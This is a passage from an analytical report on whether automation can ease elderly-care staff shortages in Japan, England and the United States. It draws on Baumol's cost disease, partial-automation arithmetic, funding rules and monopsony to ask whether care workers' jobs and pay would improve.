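# Automation in elderly care: whether it can scale, and what it does to care workers' jobs

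## Care work, its pay and its shortage of workers

Long-term care is help over months or years with daily activities such as washing, dressing, eating, moving and using the toilet. Older people receive it at home or in a facility. Relatives provide most of it, and paid staff provide the rest. Paid care takes many hours of work, and in most rich countries it is poorly paid and short of workers. Governments and companies have therefore tried for years to automate some of it with lifting aids, bed sensors, companion robots and, more recently, software that writes care records.

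Whether technology can make it possible to care for as many people as ageing societies will need to is a separate question from whether it makes care workers' jobs better. A nursing home could use sensors to give each night worker twice as many residents, and leave that worker more harried than before. A lifting aid may prevent a back injury even if it saves no time.

### A day shift

In this report, a care worker is a paid worker who gives this help and is not a registered nurse. Job titles include care assistant, nursing assistant, home health aide and personal care aide.

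At seven the care worker hears from the night staff who slept badly and who fell. The worker then helps each resident to the toilet, washes and dresses them, and moves them from bed to wheelchair, sometimes with a hoist or a colleague's help. At breakfast the worker feeds a man with dementia who swallows slowly, and watches for choking while two others at the table wait for someone to cut up their food. Later in the morning the worker makes beds, sorts laundry and records what everyone ate and drank. A woman asks for the fourth time when her husband is coming. He died ten years ago, and the worker has to decide what to answer. After lunch the worker gives baths, helps residents to the toilet again, talks to a resident's daughter on the telephone, writes more notes and hands over to the next shift.

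Direct care is time spent with the person cared for, such as washing, feeding and lifting them. Indirect care includes handovers, notes, making beds and laundry. Both can involve physical, emotional and cognitive work, and a single task often involves all three. Washing an old woman, for example, takes strength, tact about her embarrassment, and enough attention to notice a red patch on her heel that may become a pressure sore. If a machine did the scrubbing, someone would still have to watch for such signs.

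Care at home adds other tasks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition of care work, as reproduced by the Lithuanian Ministry of Health, includes cooking, shopping and managing money as well as eating, washing and dressing. Care workers have also taken on some healthcare. *Social care vacancies fall to lowest level in a decade* (Eichler, 2026) summarises the annual report of Skills for Care, the body that collects workforce data for England. Staff other than nurses carry out delegated healthcare in 59% of the regulated services that responded. Only 37% of care workers have a qualification at level 2 (roughly the standard of school exams at 16) or above, down from 48% in 2018/19.

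### Workers, pay and turnover in four countries

Across 31 countries, the OECD counts an average of five long-term care workers, including nurses, for every 100 people aged 65 and over. The ratio ranges from 0.2 in Greece to 13.0 in Norway. The average was the same in 2013 and 2023, but the ratio fell notably in some countries, including the United States.

Japan has about six care workers per 100 older people, based on Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare figures of 2.15 million care workers in 2022 and 36 million people over 65 in 2020. Portugal has 0.8 care workers per 100 older people and 3.9 care beds per 1,000, according to The Portugal News (2025), which draws on OECD data. Older people in Portugal presumably need as much help as those elsewhere, but where paid workers are this few, they rely on relatives or go without care. The OECD estimates that about one in eight people aged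 50 and over across 25 countries give unpaid care.

Care workers in England, the part of the United Kingdom with the fullest data, typically earn little more than the minimum wage. The median care worker outside local government earned £12.60 an hour in December 2025 (Homecare Association, 2026). That was 39p above the minimum, and 26% of care workers earned within 10p of it. The minimum rose to £12.71 in April 2026, so employers legally had to raise the pay of at least half of these workers. The Low Pay Commission (2025), which advises the government on the minimum wage, compares the minimum with two-thirds of median hourly pay across the economy. A typical English care worker therefore earns somewhere near two-thirds of what a typical employee does.

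Care workers in England with several years in the job earn only 7p an hour more than less experienced colleagues, according to the King's Fund's *Social care 360*, an ongoing review of English data. The difference was 33p in 2016. Care workers earned more than shop assistants in 2012/13, but about the same by 2023/24.

Monthly pay for Japanese care workers rose from 64% of the all-industry average in 2015 to 71% in 2024. Shiga Prefecture's *介護人材の確保・定着・育成について*, a regional government paper on care staffing, gives the 2024 national averages as ¥313,600 in care and ¥439,200 across all industries. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) cites hourly pay of ¥965 for care workers in 2017, when the average minimum wage was ¥902.

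Care workers in the United States earn little because of their working hours as well as their hourly pay. Kezia Scales of PHI, a research and advocacy organisation for care workers, reports in Generations that their median wage was $17.36 an hour in 2024. Forty hours a week at that rate would bring in about $36,000 a year. Median annual earnings are $26,000 because many of the jobs are part-time or have unstable schedules, and 49% of the workforce relies on public assistance.

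Turnover varies more than pay does. In England it was 23.6% across the sector in 2025/26, according to Tomorrow's Care's *The Care Workers’ Charity Responds to Skills for Care’s Latest Workforce Report*. Eichler gives a turnover of 34.3% for care workers, falling to 15.3% where employers combine competitive pay, guaranteed hours, training, qualifications and full-time work. This 19-point gap is large enough to take seriously, but it is a correlation, and good employers may differ in other ways or attract people who already meant to stay.

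According to Shiga Prefecture, turnover among care workers in Japan used to exceed the all-industry average but has recently been below it. The all-industry rate was 13.7% in 2025, according to MHLW's national employment survey (*令和７（2025）年「雇用動向調査」の調査結果を公表します*). Recruiting care workers seems to be a harder problem than retaining them, since Eggleston and colleagues put the ratio of job offers to applicants in care at about twice the national average.

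In a Japanese government survey cited by Eggleston and colleagues, 14.3% of people who had quit care work gave lower back pain as a reason. *The long-term care sector* (Cantalupi, D’Occhio and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Labour Authority, finds that non-fatal accidents are more common in care than in the EU economy as a whole. It also finds that workers aged 50 or above make up more than 40% of the EU's care workforce, which affects how much lifting the workforce can do and how many workers will soon retire. The OECD (2024) reports that more than 45% of care workers are exposed to mental health risk factors.

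### How large the shortage is

Care Talk's *Adult social care vacancy rate falls to lowest level in a decade* reports that England's rate fell to 6.2% in 2025/26, still around three times the rate in the wider economy, with about 96,000 posts empty on any given day. The fall was largely due to workers arriving from abroad. The King's Fund estimates that between March 2022 and March 2024 around 185,000 people took up direct care jobs after arriving in the UK. The government has since closed the dedicated visa route, and new recruits from abroad fell to 30,000 in 2025/26. The number of posts held by British nationals fell by 40,000 in the same year.

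Other countries rely on migrants as well. More than one in four care workers in the United States are immigrants. The OECD found that the foreign-born share of the care workforce in 26 European countries rose from 14% in 2014 to 21% in 2024. In 2019, Japan introduced a visa for skilled workers, including care staff.

A vacancy rate counts only the jobs that employers have the money to advertise. It leaves out people who need help that nobody pays for, so it can fall while need goes unmet. Projections of future need use different methods to try to account for this unmet need.

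| | Workforce | Projection | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2.15 million care workers (2022) | 2.72 million needed in 2040 | 27% |
| England | 1.59 million filled posts (2025/26) | 410,000 more posts needed by 2040 | 26% |
| United States | 5.4 million direct care workers | 772,000 more jobs by 2034 | 14% |

The English and American counts include staff who support younger disabled adults, and the American projection is of jobs that employers will create, which is not the same as need. PHI expects American employers also to have 8.9 million openings over the decade as workers change occupation or leave the labour force. That is more than the number of new jobs, and more than one and a half times the present workforce. Colombo and Suzuki (2023) estimate that OECD countries together will need 60% more care workers by 2040, or another 13.5 million.

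Japan's often-quoted gap of 570,000 care workers is the difference between the number needed in 2040 and the number employed in 2022. MHLW's *第９期介護保険事業計画に基づく介護職員の必要数について*, the ministry's estimate of care staff needed, calculates the need by adding up the prefectures' own projections. The gap is not a forecast of how many workers will be missing in 2040, since the workforce may grow or shrink before then. Shiga prefecture also forecasts supply, which it expects to fall from 20,500 workers in 2024 to 18,800 in 2040 while need rises to 27,800. That would leave Shiga 32% short, compared with the 21% implied by the national figure.

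WAM, a public agency that lends to welfare facilities, surveyed 935 Japanese nursing homes, and 64.0% said they were already short of staff (WAM, 2026). That share was down from 69.0% in the previous survey, but the average shortfall among homes that were short of staff rose from 3.6 to 5.5 people.

### Who pays, and who sets the staffing

Japan has had public long-term care insurance since 2000. Local officials assess each person's level of need, and the government sets the fee for each service, which economists call an administered price. Eggleston and colleagues explain that the fee is the same for every nursing home, so homes cannot charge more for better care and instead compete on location, convenience and reputation. To raise care workers' pay, the government pays supplements on top of the fee, as described in MHLW's *介護人材確保と職場環境改善・生産性向上、経営支援について* (2025), a paper on care staffing and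 productivity.

England leaves individuals to pay more of the bill. Councils pay only for people who pass a test of needs and means. Li and Hussein (2026) note in *Understanding the adult social care market in England* that fewer than half of requests for state funding succeed. The share of older people with council-funded long-term care fell from 8.2% in 2003/04 to 3.6% in 2023/24, according to an analysis in the regulator CQC's annual review, *The state of health care and adult social care in England 2024/25*. Councils buy most of this care from independent companies and charities, and the fees they offer limit what those employers can pay. Economists studying low care wages look at these fees and at employers' power over their staff.

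The United States relies heavily on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to fund care. Scales lists Medicaid cuts and the reversal of federal minimum staffing standards for nursing homes among the threats to care workers' recent wage gains.

A staffing ratio is the number of residents per care worker or nurse, and the law often limits it. A ratio of 3:1 means three residents to one worker. If the rule counts full-time staff on the payroll, a home with 60 residents needs 20 of them. At 40 hours each, they supply 800 hours a week. Spread over the 168 hours in a week, that is fewer than five people on duty at once on average, or about one for every 13 residents. Holidays and sickness reduce the number on duty further.

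Staffing ratios and regulated prices limit what a manager can gain from a machine. If a sensor system frees an hour of staff time a night in a home already at its legal minimum, the manager can neither cut that hour from the rota nor charge residents more for quieter nights. The gain has to come from elsewhere, such as staff staying in their jobs longer. Japan's long-stay nursing homes can gain little by filling empty beds, since they are already about 97% full. Japan has begun to relax its staffing rule for some facilities that use technology.

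Care also has to happen where the person is. A company can move a call centre to a country with younger workers, but a care worker in Manila can't help a man in Osaka out of the bath. Some indirect work, such as checking records or watching alarms, could move abroad, though someone nearby still has to answer the alarm. Workers instead move to where care is needed, which is one reason for the reliance on migrants. Home care workers also travel between clients during the day, and the Homecare Association points out that hourly pay has to cover that travel. Work so closely tied to a place and a person's body is a standard example of cost disease, the tendency of services with slow productivity growth to become relatively more expensive.

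### What a machine does to a job

Augmentation is technology that makes a worker's hour more useful or less harmful while the worker stays in the job. Substitution is technology that reduces the paid hours needed to care for the same number of people. Eggleston and colleagues similarly distinguish productivity-enhancing from task-replacing effects, and conclude that it is not possible to tell from theory alone which will be larger in a nursing home.

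Suppose a hoist lets one worker move a resident who used to need two, saving the second worker ten minutes. That worker could use the time to talk longer with the resident, help another resident or rest, or the employer could cut paid hours to reduce the wage bill. The outcome depends on the manager, the staffing rule, the fee and the staff's bargaining power, not on the hoist's design.

Judging whether the job becomes more dignified requires a practical test. In *Dignity at Work* (2001), the American sociologist Randy Hodson treated dignity as self-respect and the respect of others, and compared ethnographies of many workplaces to see what threatened it. He named four threats: mismanagement and abuse, overwork, limits on autonomy, and employee involvement schemes that ask for commitment without giving real influence. Pay is not one of the four, but it must be added for a sector that struggles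 to recruit. The table lists conditions based on this idea that an outsider could check.

| Condition | What to look at | What counts as drudgery |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Hourly rate against the legal minimum and the median; reward for experience | Years of skill that add pennies |
| Physical safety | Injuries, back pain, assaults | Lifting by hand what a hoist could lift |
| Pace and rest | Residents per worker on duty; breaks actually taken | Washing people against the clock |
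| Discretion | Who decides the order and manner of tasks | Following a screen's list whatever state the resident is in |
| Secure hours | Guaranteed hours, notice of shifts, paid travel | Unpaid waiting between visits |
| Privacy | What sensors and apps record about staff, and who sees it | Constant tracking that only managers can read |
| A say | Staff's part in choosing, changing and refusing equipment | Using a device that slows the task because head office bought it |

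Drudgery in this sense is different from unpleasantness. Changing a soiled bed is unpleasant, but it matters a great deal to the person in it, and a good worker does it well. Typing the same fluid intake into three forms is clean and easy but closer to drudgery.

Care work already does poorly on several measures of job quality. The Resolution Foundation's *Care to negotiate?* (2025) finds that 21% of workers in UK adult social care are on zero-hours contracts, which guarantee no work in any given week, and cites estimates that over 21,000 workers in the sector are paid less than the legal minimum. The MHLW paper records anxiety among Japanese home-care workers about going alone into clients' houses. England now surveys its care workers regularly about their quality of life at work. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Work-related quality of life of the adult social care workforce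 in England* (2026) reports over 3,000 responses to the second wave. The third wave asks about harassment, training, contract terms and the intention to leave, according to Dementia Community's *Adult Social Care Workforce Survey (Wave 3) seeking participants*. A care company could ask its workers much the same questions before and after introducing a new system to find out whether their jobs had improved.

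### What would count as scale

In this report, scale means widespread use that changes the number of people cared for per paid hour. Manufacturers tend to describe it in units sold. A nursing home that fits a sensor to every bed adds to those sales, and its nights may be calmer and its residents safer. But if it keeps the same staff and residents, it cares for no more people per paid hour than before.

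If Japan's care workforce stayed at its 2022 size, 2.15 million workers would have to do the work that the ministry projects will need 2.72 million in 2040. The paid time spent on the same care would have to fall by 21%, or about 100 minutes of every eight-hour shift. On Shiga's forecast, in which the supply of workers shrinks, the figure is nearer 155 minutes. Workers would have to spend all of that time caring for additional people. A device that frees ten minutes a shift would close a tenth of the national gap if workers spent all ten minutes on other residents.

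## Theory: how far care work can be made more productive

The usual economic account of why care keeps getting more expensive comes from a study of orchestras and theatres. In *Performing Arts*, Baumol and Bowen (1966) studied why American performing companies were always short of money. Output per working hour in the United States had grown by roughly 2% a year for half a century, while a concert still took as many players and as many minutes as before. Orchestras still had to raise pay to keep musicians from leaving for other jobs. They couldn't cover the increase by producing more per hour, as a car factory could, so they had to find the money elsewhere.

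### Baumol's premises

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, turned this into a general model of cost disease. Its essential premise is that economic activities fall into two kinds. In the first, inventions, machinery and large-scale production keep raising output per hour. In the second, output per hour rises only occasionally. Baumol held that an activity's kind depends on its technology, and that the difference comes from the role labour plays. In the first kind, labour is a means of making a product, and someone buying an air conditioner doesn't know or care how many hours of work went into it. In the second, the labour "is itself the end product". Parents care how many pupils share a teacher, and a half-hour horn quintet takes five players a total of two and a half hours of labour, which better management cannot reduce.

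Three further premises keep the mathematics simple: labour is the only cost, wages in both sectors move together, and wages rise as fast as productivity in the progressive sector. Baumol thought the argument could hold without any of them, though he called the second far more important than the first. Pay in one job can lag behind pay in others for a while, but not for ever unless the job is disappearing.

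If productivity outside care grows by a rate g each year and wages grow with it, the labour cost of a manufactured item stays the same, because each hour of work costs more but produces proportionately more. The cost of an hour of care rises by g each year, with no productivity gain to offset it. After t years, an hour of care costs (1 + g)^t times as much relative to other goods. With growth of 2% a year for 30 years, that is 1.02^30, or 1.81. An hour of care that costs as much as ten kilos of rice today would then cost as much as eighteen.

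The 81% rise depends heavily on the assumption that productivity in care does not grow. If it grew by 0.5% a year, the relative cost of care would rise by 56%, and at 1% a year, by 34%.

Baumol argued that if buyers cut back as the price of a stagnant service rises, the service shrinks and may vanish. If society insists on keeping the output of both sectors in proportion, a growing share of the workforce has to move into the stagnant one, and the growth of the whole economy slows towards zero. He expected some services to survive as luxuries, some to survive on public money, and others to pass to amateurs (in elderly care, relatives), which could lower their quality.

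The proportionality condition fits care badly. The number of people who need help bathing depends on age and illness, and it does not double just because factories double their output.

### Whether the hour is the product

Baumol's premise that the labour is itself the product is only partly true of care. A resident who is frightened at night needs a worker's time, and shortening the visit would make the care worse. Feeding someone who swallows slowly is similar. But the hours spent on laundry or copying fluid charts have no value in themselves, as in manufacturing, and a nursing home could reduce them without residents noticing. Lifting and washing are harder to classify, because some people would be glad to have a machine do them and others would miss the company.

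Baumol allowed for such mixtures. He called the division between the two kinds a matter of degree, and noted that the jet aeroplane had made a New York professor more productive at giving lectures in California. Similarly, a better route between clients makes a home care worker more productive without shortening the visits.

Recording and broadcasting also gave the arts a more radical way round the limit. Peter Albin, one of the economists who reviewed *Performing Arts*, pointed out that they had enormously increased the audience per hour of performance. But a recording or broadcast is a different product from a live concert, and Albin thought the new products made the live companies' position worse by competing for customers. A bed sensor similarly lets one night worker watch over thirty rooms, which is a different service from looking in on thirty people. It may be better or worse, depending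 on whether the resident wants someone to look in.

Quality can also rise while the hours stay the same. A hoist can make a ten-minute move painless, and a sensor can spare residents from being woken for a routine check. This is augmentation, and it weakens the pessimistic reading of cost disease, since families paying 81% more for an hour of care would get a better hour than they can buy now. But it doesn't increase the number of people a given workforce can look after.

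### Whether a richer society can afford it

Suppose that 3 of every 100 workers in a country give care, the other 97 make everything else, and all earn the same. If the output of the 97 grows 2% a year, they produce 81% more after 30 years. The 3 give the same amount of care as before, but their pay also rises by 81%. Care still takes 3% of national income. Its price has risen by 81% relative to other goods, but an hour of care still costs other workers an hour's pay.

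Baumol later stressed this point himself. In an op-ed based on his 2012 book *The Cost Disease*, he named the main threat as "the illusion that society cannot afford" such services. He seems right about a country's total resources, but the people who receive care are mostly not the people whose wages have risen. For a pensioner whose income rises only in line with prices, an hour of care would become 81% more expensive in real terms. The pensioner would have to buy less of it or rely on someone else's taxes.

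The share also stays at 3% only if the amount of care stays the same, but ageing adds more people who need care, and richer families may want more help for each of them. Andersen and Kreiner (2016), in *Baumol's cost disease and the sustainability of the welfare state*, examined the apparent choice between higher taxes, spending cuts and less redistribution. They found that the welfare state is sustainable under Baumol's assumptions, because a government can adjust income taxes to preserve services without making any household worse off. This adjustment raises average tax rates at every level of income, so voters have to accept higher rates for a service that looks the same as before. Bergh (2016), in *The Future of Welfare Services*, similarly saw no immediate threat to the Nordic countries' finances, but saw consequences for political support.

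AI could make the tax problem harder even as it makes countries richer. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models European economies that tax labour more heavily than capital and fund public services from taxes. In the main scenario, automation raises output by 12% and moves faster in the private sector than in public services. If public services keep up with what people want, the budget deficit grows by nearly one percentage point of value added, the economy's total output net of bought-in inputs. Almost all of that increase comes from income shifting from labour to capital, which governments tax less. Cost disease adds less than a tenth of a point. If governments hold services at their present level in real terms, the deficit shrinks by 1.5 points.

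In the model's intermediate scenario, public services grow by 7.3% without adding to fiscal pressure, while people would want 11.3%. The model treats public services as a single sector, so these figures are at best a rough guide to elderly care, but they suggest that tax design matters more to the affordability of care than Baumol's mechanism does.

Bastani and colleagues also found that wages rise if new capital flows in freely but fall if the capital stock is fixed. Baumol's assumption that pay keeps up with productivity may therefore fail under AI. Separately, employers and public fees hold down care workers' pay in particular.

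### The arithmetic of partial automation

Machines can help with only some of a care worker's tasks. Let p be the share of paid hours that machines can help with, and q the fraction of those hours that they save. Looking after one person then takes 1 − pq of the hours it used to take, so each worker can look after 1/(1 − pq) times as many people. If machines help with 30% of hours and save half of them, they save 15% of all hours, and each worker can look after about 18% more people (1/0.85 ≈ 1.18).

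| Share of hours machines help with (p) | Saves a quarter of them | Saves half | Saves three quarters | Saves all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 11% | 18% | 25% |
| 30% | 8% | 18% | 29% | 43% |
| 50% | 14% | 33% | 60% | 100% |

The right-hand column shows the maximum productivity gain. If machines can help with only 30% of the hours, people must still work the other 70%, so the gain cannot exceed 43%, however good the machines become. Each successive device also adds less. A first device that halves the 30% brings an 18% gain. A second that halves the remaining 15% brings the total to 29%, and a third that halves the remainder again brings it to 36%.

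The saving has to be net of the time staff spend on the machine. If software saves a worker thirty minutes of typing but needs ten minutes of checking, the net saving is twenty minutes. Time spent fetching a hoist, charging a robot or walking to a false alarm also reduces q, and q is negative if a device takes more staff time than it saves.

Partial automation delays the effects of cost disease but does not end them. Cutting the hours of care per person by 15% offsets about eight years of 2% wage growth, ignoring the cost of the machines. After that, care is as expensive relative to other goods as it was at the start, and its relative cost continues to rise unless new devices keep reducing the hours needed.

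### Bottleneck tasks

Economists studying how much AI could speed up whole economies have found much the same limit. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) drew on Baumol to argue that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". Jones and Tonetti (2026) call such tasks weak links in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. In their model, every task is necessary, so total output stays finite even if some tasks are done in infinite quantity.

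How much the weak links limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how far plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If machines do a share p of the tasks in unlimited quantities and people do the rest, output can reach at most (1/(1 − p))^(1/(1 − σ)) times its level without machines. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the same expression as a "human-bottleneck bound" on AI research. When σ is zero, tasks must be done in fixed proportions, and the expression gives the ceiling in the table, a 43% gain in output when p is 30%. If σ is instead 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for the American economy, the maximum gain for the same p is 66%.

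Care is probably closer to the lower figure. Constant monitoring can substitute for some night rounds, but extra clean sheets do not make up for a missed meal.

Jones and Tonetti cite the history of computing as evidence for a low σ. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of income in American private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Computing became so cheap that firms spend a smaller share of their income on it, while the scarce inputs keep their value. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of an essay by Jones, makes a similar point about software. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so making it all free would increase output by only a limited amount. In a nursing home where record-keeping took 10% of paid hours, software that did all of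 it flawlessly would let each worker care for 11% more people.

Extending machines to new tasks has mattered more than perfecting them on old ones, which is a more encouraging finding for care. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth since then in total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) would not have happened. The estimate rests partly on asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they themselves call heroic. The table shows the same pattern, since raising p from 30% to 50% increases an initial 18% gain by more than raising q from half to three quarters does.

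It is harder to say which tasks will resist automation longest. Jones and Tonetti cite Moravec's paradox, that what people find easy, such as walking, seeing and handling things, tends to be hard for machines. Washing and dressing someone requires all three. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) formalizes this using bottlenecks. Roughly, a task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only if the task does too, or if a little more of it becomes enormously valuable. The paper assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks. If computing power is limited, a high cost of automation is enough to keep people in those jobs. If computing power grows without limit, people stay in them only if at least one essential physical task is infinitely costly to automate.

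Bathing and lifting seem expensive to automate, but not infinitely expensive. An infinite cost is easier to believe for time that a person wants to spend with another human being, and Baumol's argument is also strongest for those hours.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disputes Jones's timing. Jones's fastest scenario has economic growth reaching 13% by 2040, but the blog's author expects faster automation to push it to at least 30%. For care, this disagreement affects how fast p will rise, but not the formula. Under the formula, the gains grow fastest when p is already high. With perfect machines, a p of 50% doubles the number of people each worker can serve, and a p of 90% multiplies it by ten. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise expects large gains only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. A care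 sector could therefore go through years of useful but modest devices and then change quickly, if machines ever learn most of the physical work.

### What Japan would need

On the MHLW projection, Japan would have to save 21% of paid hours by 2040 to close its gap through technology alone. Part-time work does not distort that figure, since the ministry's full-time equivalents, which rise from 1.63 million to 2.06 million, also give 21%. The workforce has since shrunk to 2.126 million care workers in both 2023 and 2024, according to the latest MHLW count, which raises the saving needed to 22%. The previous projection implied a saving of about 25%, since it put the need in 2040 at 690,000 more workers than in 2019 (Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, 2023).

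For pq to reach 21%, machines that can help with 30% of paid hours would have to save 70% of those hours. Machines that save half of the hours they help with would have to help with 42% of all paid hours. Machines that can help with only 20% of paid hours would fall just short, even if they saved all of those hours.

MHLW proposes to combine technology with other measures. The five kinds it lists are better pay, a wider range of recruits, retention together with productivity, a more attractive profession, and better conditions for receiving foreign workers. If measures other than technology supplied half of the 570,000 extra workers, technology would need to save only about 10% of hours. A p of 30% and a q of 35% would be enough to achieve this.

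### Four uses of saved time

All of this assumes that workers spend every saved minute caring for additional people. Saved time can also go to more care per person, rest for staff or lower costs. The home in the earlier staffing example, with 60 residents and 20 full-time workers, pays for 800 hours of work a week. If machines free 15% of those hours, the manager has 120 hours to allocate.

| Use of the 120 hours | What happens in the home | People cared for per paid hour |
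|---|---|---|
| More care per person | Each resident gets about 17 more minutes a day | Unchanged |
| More people per worker | The same staff look after about 70 residents | Up by about 18% |
| Rest for staff | Each worker gets 72 minutes of slack in an eight-hour shift | Unchanged |
| Lower cost | The home employs 17 workers | Up by about 18% |

Cutting staff to lower costs eases a national shortage of care workers only if the three workers who leave take care jobs elsewhere. Giving workers more rest may ease the shortage indirectly, by keeping people in the job who would otherwise have quit with bad backs. Under a 3:1 staffing rule, this home could neither assign more residents to each worker nor cut staff.

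Time saved by a machine can go to better care, easier jobs or covering for missing staff, so a government that promises all three from the same device is counting the same time more than once. If Japanese employers put half of the saved time into longer baths and proper breaks, machines would have to free 42% of paid hours to close the staffing gap, twice the headline figure of 21%.

### Why output is hard to measure

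The simplest measure of productivity in a nursing home is residents per worker, and it can rise while care gets worse. If the manager of the same home buys no machines but dismisses three workers and tells the other seventeen to hurry, residents per worker rise from 3 to 3.5, the same 18% gain as in the automated home. The residents get shorter baths and wait longer for the toilet, and the staff lose their breaks. Baumol's example of class size has the same problem, because more pupils per teacher counts as higher productivity even though parents see it as worse teaching.

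National figures have this problem too. According to the latest MHLW count, the number of people certified as needing care or support rose from 6.97 million in 2022 to 7.20 million in 2024, while the number of care workers fell by 28,000. That left about 5% more certified people per worker. Better equipment might explain some of the increase, but so might hurried visits or people who qualify for help and don't receive it.

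Over a longer period, however, the ratio fell from 4.4 certified people per worker in 2000 to 3.2 in 2022. On this measure, the productivity of Japanese care fell by more than a quarter, although the ministry changed its counting methods during that time. The ratio may have fallen because part-time work spread or because each person received more paid help. More help per person would be an improvement, even though it lowers measured productivity.

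Better measures would track residents' pressure sores, falls, weight loss and pain, whether they get up when they want to, and how often staff get hurt. These outcomes are hard to interpret because most nursing home residents grow frailer whatever the staff do, and good care for a dying resident may mean a comfortable last week. Researchers can credit a machine with an improvement only if they know how similar residents fared without it.

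## Theory: why higher productivity may not raise care workers' pay

Suppose a device lets a nursing home give the same care with 15% fewer paid hours. If the home passed the whole saving on to its staff, it could raise hourly pay by about 18% without increasing its wage bill. An English care worker on £12.60 an hour would then earn £14.82. That is the most the device could add to hourly pay, and the home would still have to buy the device.

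Higher productivity raises care workers' pay only if the time saved also saves or earns the employer money, and the employer has a reason to share it. Pay also depends on how automation changes the work, because jobs that more people can do tend to pay less.

### Fixed fees

A nursing home under an administered price gets the same fee for each resident however long the work takes. Unlike a car maker that needs fewer hours per car, it can't cut its price to sell more. Saving time leaves the home with more money only if it takes more residents or pays for fewer hours. A full home already at its legal minimum of staff can do neither, so the device may give its workers proper breaks but doesn't provide money to raise their pay.

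Home care companies can even lose income by saving time. Where a council pays by the hour, a device that shortens a visit from 45 minutes to 30 cuts the company's income from that visit by a third.

Governments can also keep the saving. If officials base the fee on the cost of care, and most homes come to need fewer staff hours, they are likely to lower the fee at the next review. The money saved might pay for care for people who now go without it, which could be a good use of it, but it wouldn't raise care workers' wages.

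Conversely, a government can raise pay through the fee even if productivity hasn't changed. Home helpers in South Korea earned an average of 6,573 won an hour in early 2015, according to *A Study of Care Workers’ Wages and Relevant Factors in South Korea*. A separate payment for better working conditions brought that to 7,198 won, nearly 10% more.

American nursing homes have more freedom to raise prices, because some residents pay for themselves. In the homes that Pradhan, Ghiasi and colleagues (2026) studied in *Heterogeneous effects of nursing staff wages on turnover*, Medicaid paid for 55% of residents on average and Medicare, the public insurance for older people, for 14%. Most of the rest paid privately. A home can charge private residents more for better care. In *Worker earnings service quality and firm profitability*, Ruffini (2020) found that homes did this to cover higher minimum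 wages. A home in a poor district where nearly everyone is on Medicaid can raise little money this way.

### Employers' power over pay

Even a home that gains money from a device may not have to share it with its workers. If workers cannot easily move to another employer, the home can pay them less than their output is worth, a power called monopsony. A care worker may have only two nursing homes within reach by bus, or only one with shifts that fit school hours.

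Economists measure an employer's power to hold down pay by e, the elasticity of labour supply to a single employer. If e is 2, a home that raises pay by 1% can attract and keep 2% more staff. If a home has 20 workers on £12 an hour, a twenty-first is 5% more staff, so the home has to raise pay by 2.5%, or 30p. It has to give the other twenty the 30p as well, which costs £6 an hour, so the new worker costs a little over £18 an hour in total. The manager will hire only if the worker adds at least that much. In general, an extra worker costs the wage times (1 + 1/e). The employer stops hiring when that cost equals what the worker adds, so pay is e/(1 + e) of what the worker adds, or two thirds when e is 2.

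Monopsony lowers pay, but it doesn't by itself stop pay from rising with productivity. If the device raises the value an hour of work adds from £18 to £21.18, pay rises from £12 to £14.12 with e unchanged, so the worker gets two thirds of the gain.

A minimum wage can stop higher productivity from raising pay. Suppose an hour of work is worth £15 to an employer with enough power over wages that it would choose to pay £10, but the law requires £12.71. A device that raises the value of that hour by about 18% raises the wage the employer would choose to £11.76. That is still below the minimum, so pay stays at £12.71. Many English care employers pay within pennies of the minimum and could be in this position.

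Most of the evidence on monopsony in this area comes from hospital nurses. Sullivan (1989), in *Monopsony Power in the Market for Nurses*, estimated 1/e at about 0.79 over one year and 0.26 over three. By the formula, nurses would earn 56% of what they add on the one-year figure and 79% on the three-year figure, because more of them have time to change jobs. Staiger, Spetz and Phibbs (2010) studied a change in pay at American veterans' hospitals that led nearby hospitals to adjust their own pay, and estimated e at around 0.1 in the short run. Taken literally, that would mean nurses earn 9% of what they add, which is hard to believe. The estimate is better evidence that nurses are slow to change employers than of how far hospitals can hold down pay for years. Hirsch and Schumacher found no link between nurses' pay and the density of hospitals, according to the review *Imbalance in the health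 workforce*.

The most direct test in nursing homes provides evidence against monopsony. Matsudaira (2014), in *Monopsony in the Low-Wage Labor Market?*, studied a state law that set minimum staffing. Homes below the minimum had to hire more nurse aides. Under monopsony, they should have had to raise pay relative to competitors to do so, but they didn't. The design is strong because the law, not managers' plans, determined which homes had to hire. But the result doesn't rule out employer power everywhere. Where a minimum wage already holds pay above the level a home would choose, the home may have applicants waiting whom it can hire at the existing wage.

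Pradhan and colleagues' results, by contrast, suggest that employers have a lot of power over pay, because pay has little effect on whether workers leave. In 12,874 American homes, an extra $1 an hour reduced annual turnover among nursing assistants by only 0.35 percentage points, from an average of 62.8%. Raising average hourly compensation of $23.44 by 10% would therefore reduce turnover by less than one point. But the estimate relies on differences in pay at other homes in the same county, so it probably understates how much turnover would fall if one home raised pay alone. Kennedy, Bowblis and Abbott (2019), in *One-Two Punch of High Wages and Empowering Practices for Maintaining Care Networks*, found no significant link between high pay alone and retention in 547 Ohio homes. Homes that combined high pay with more say for staff kept 13 percentage points more of their nursing assistants.

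Monopsony in care is therefore plausible but not established. The argument that fixed fees keep higher productivity from raising wages does not depend on evidence of monopsony, because it follows from how governments pay for care.

### The care penalty

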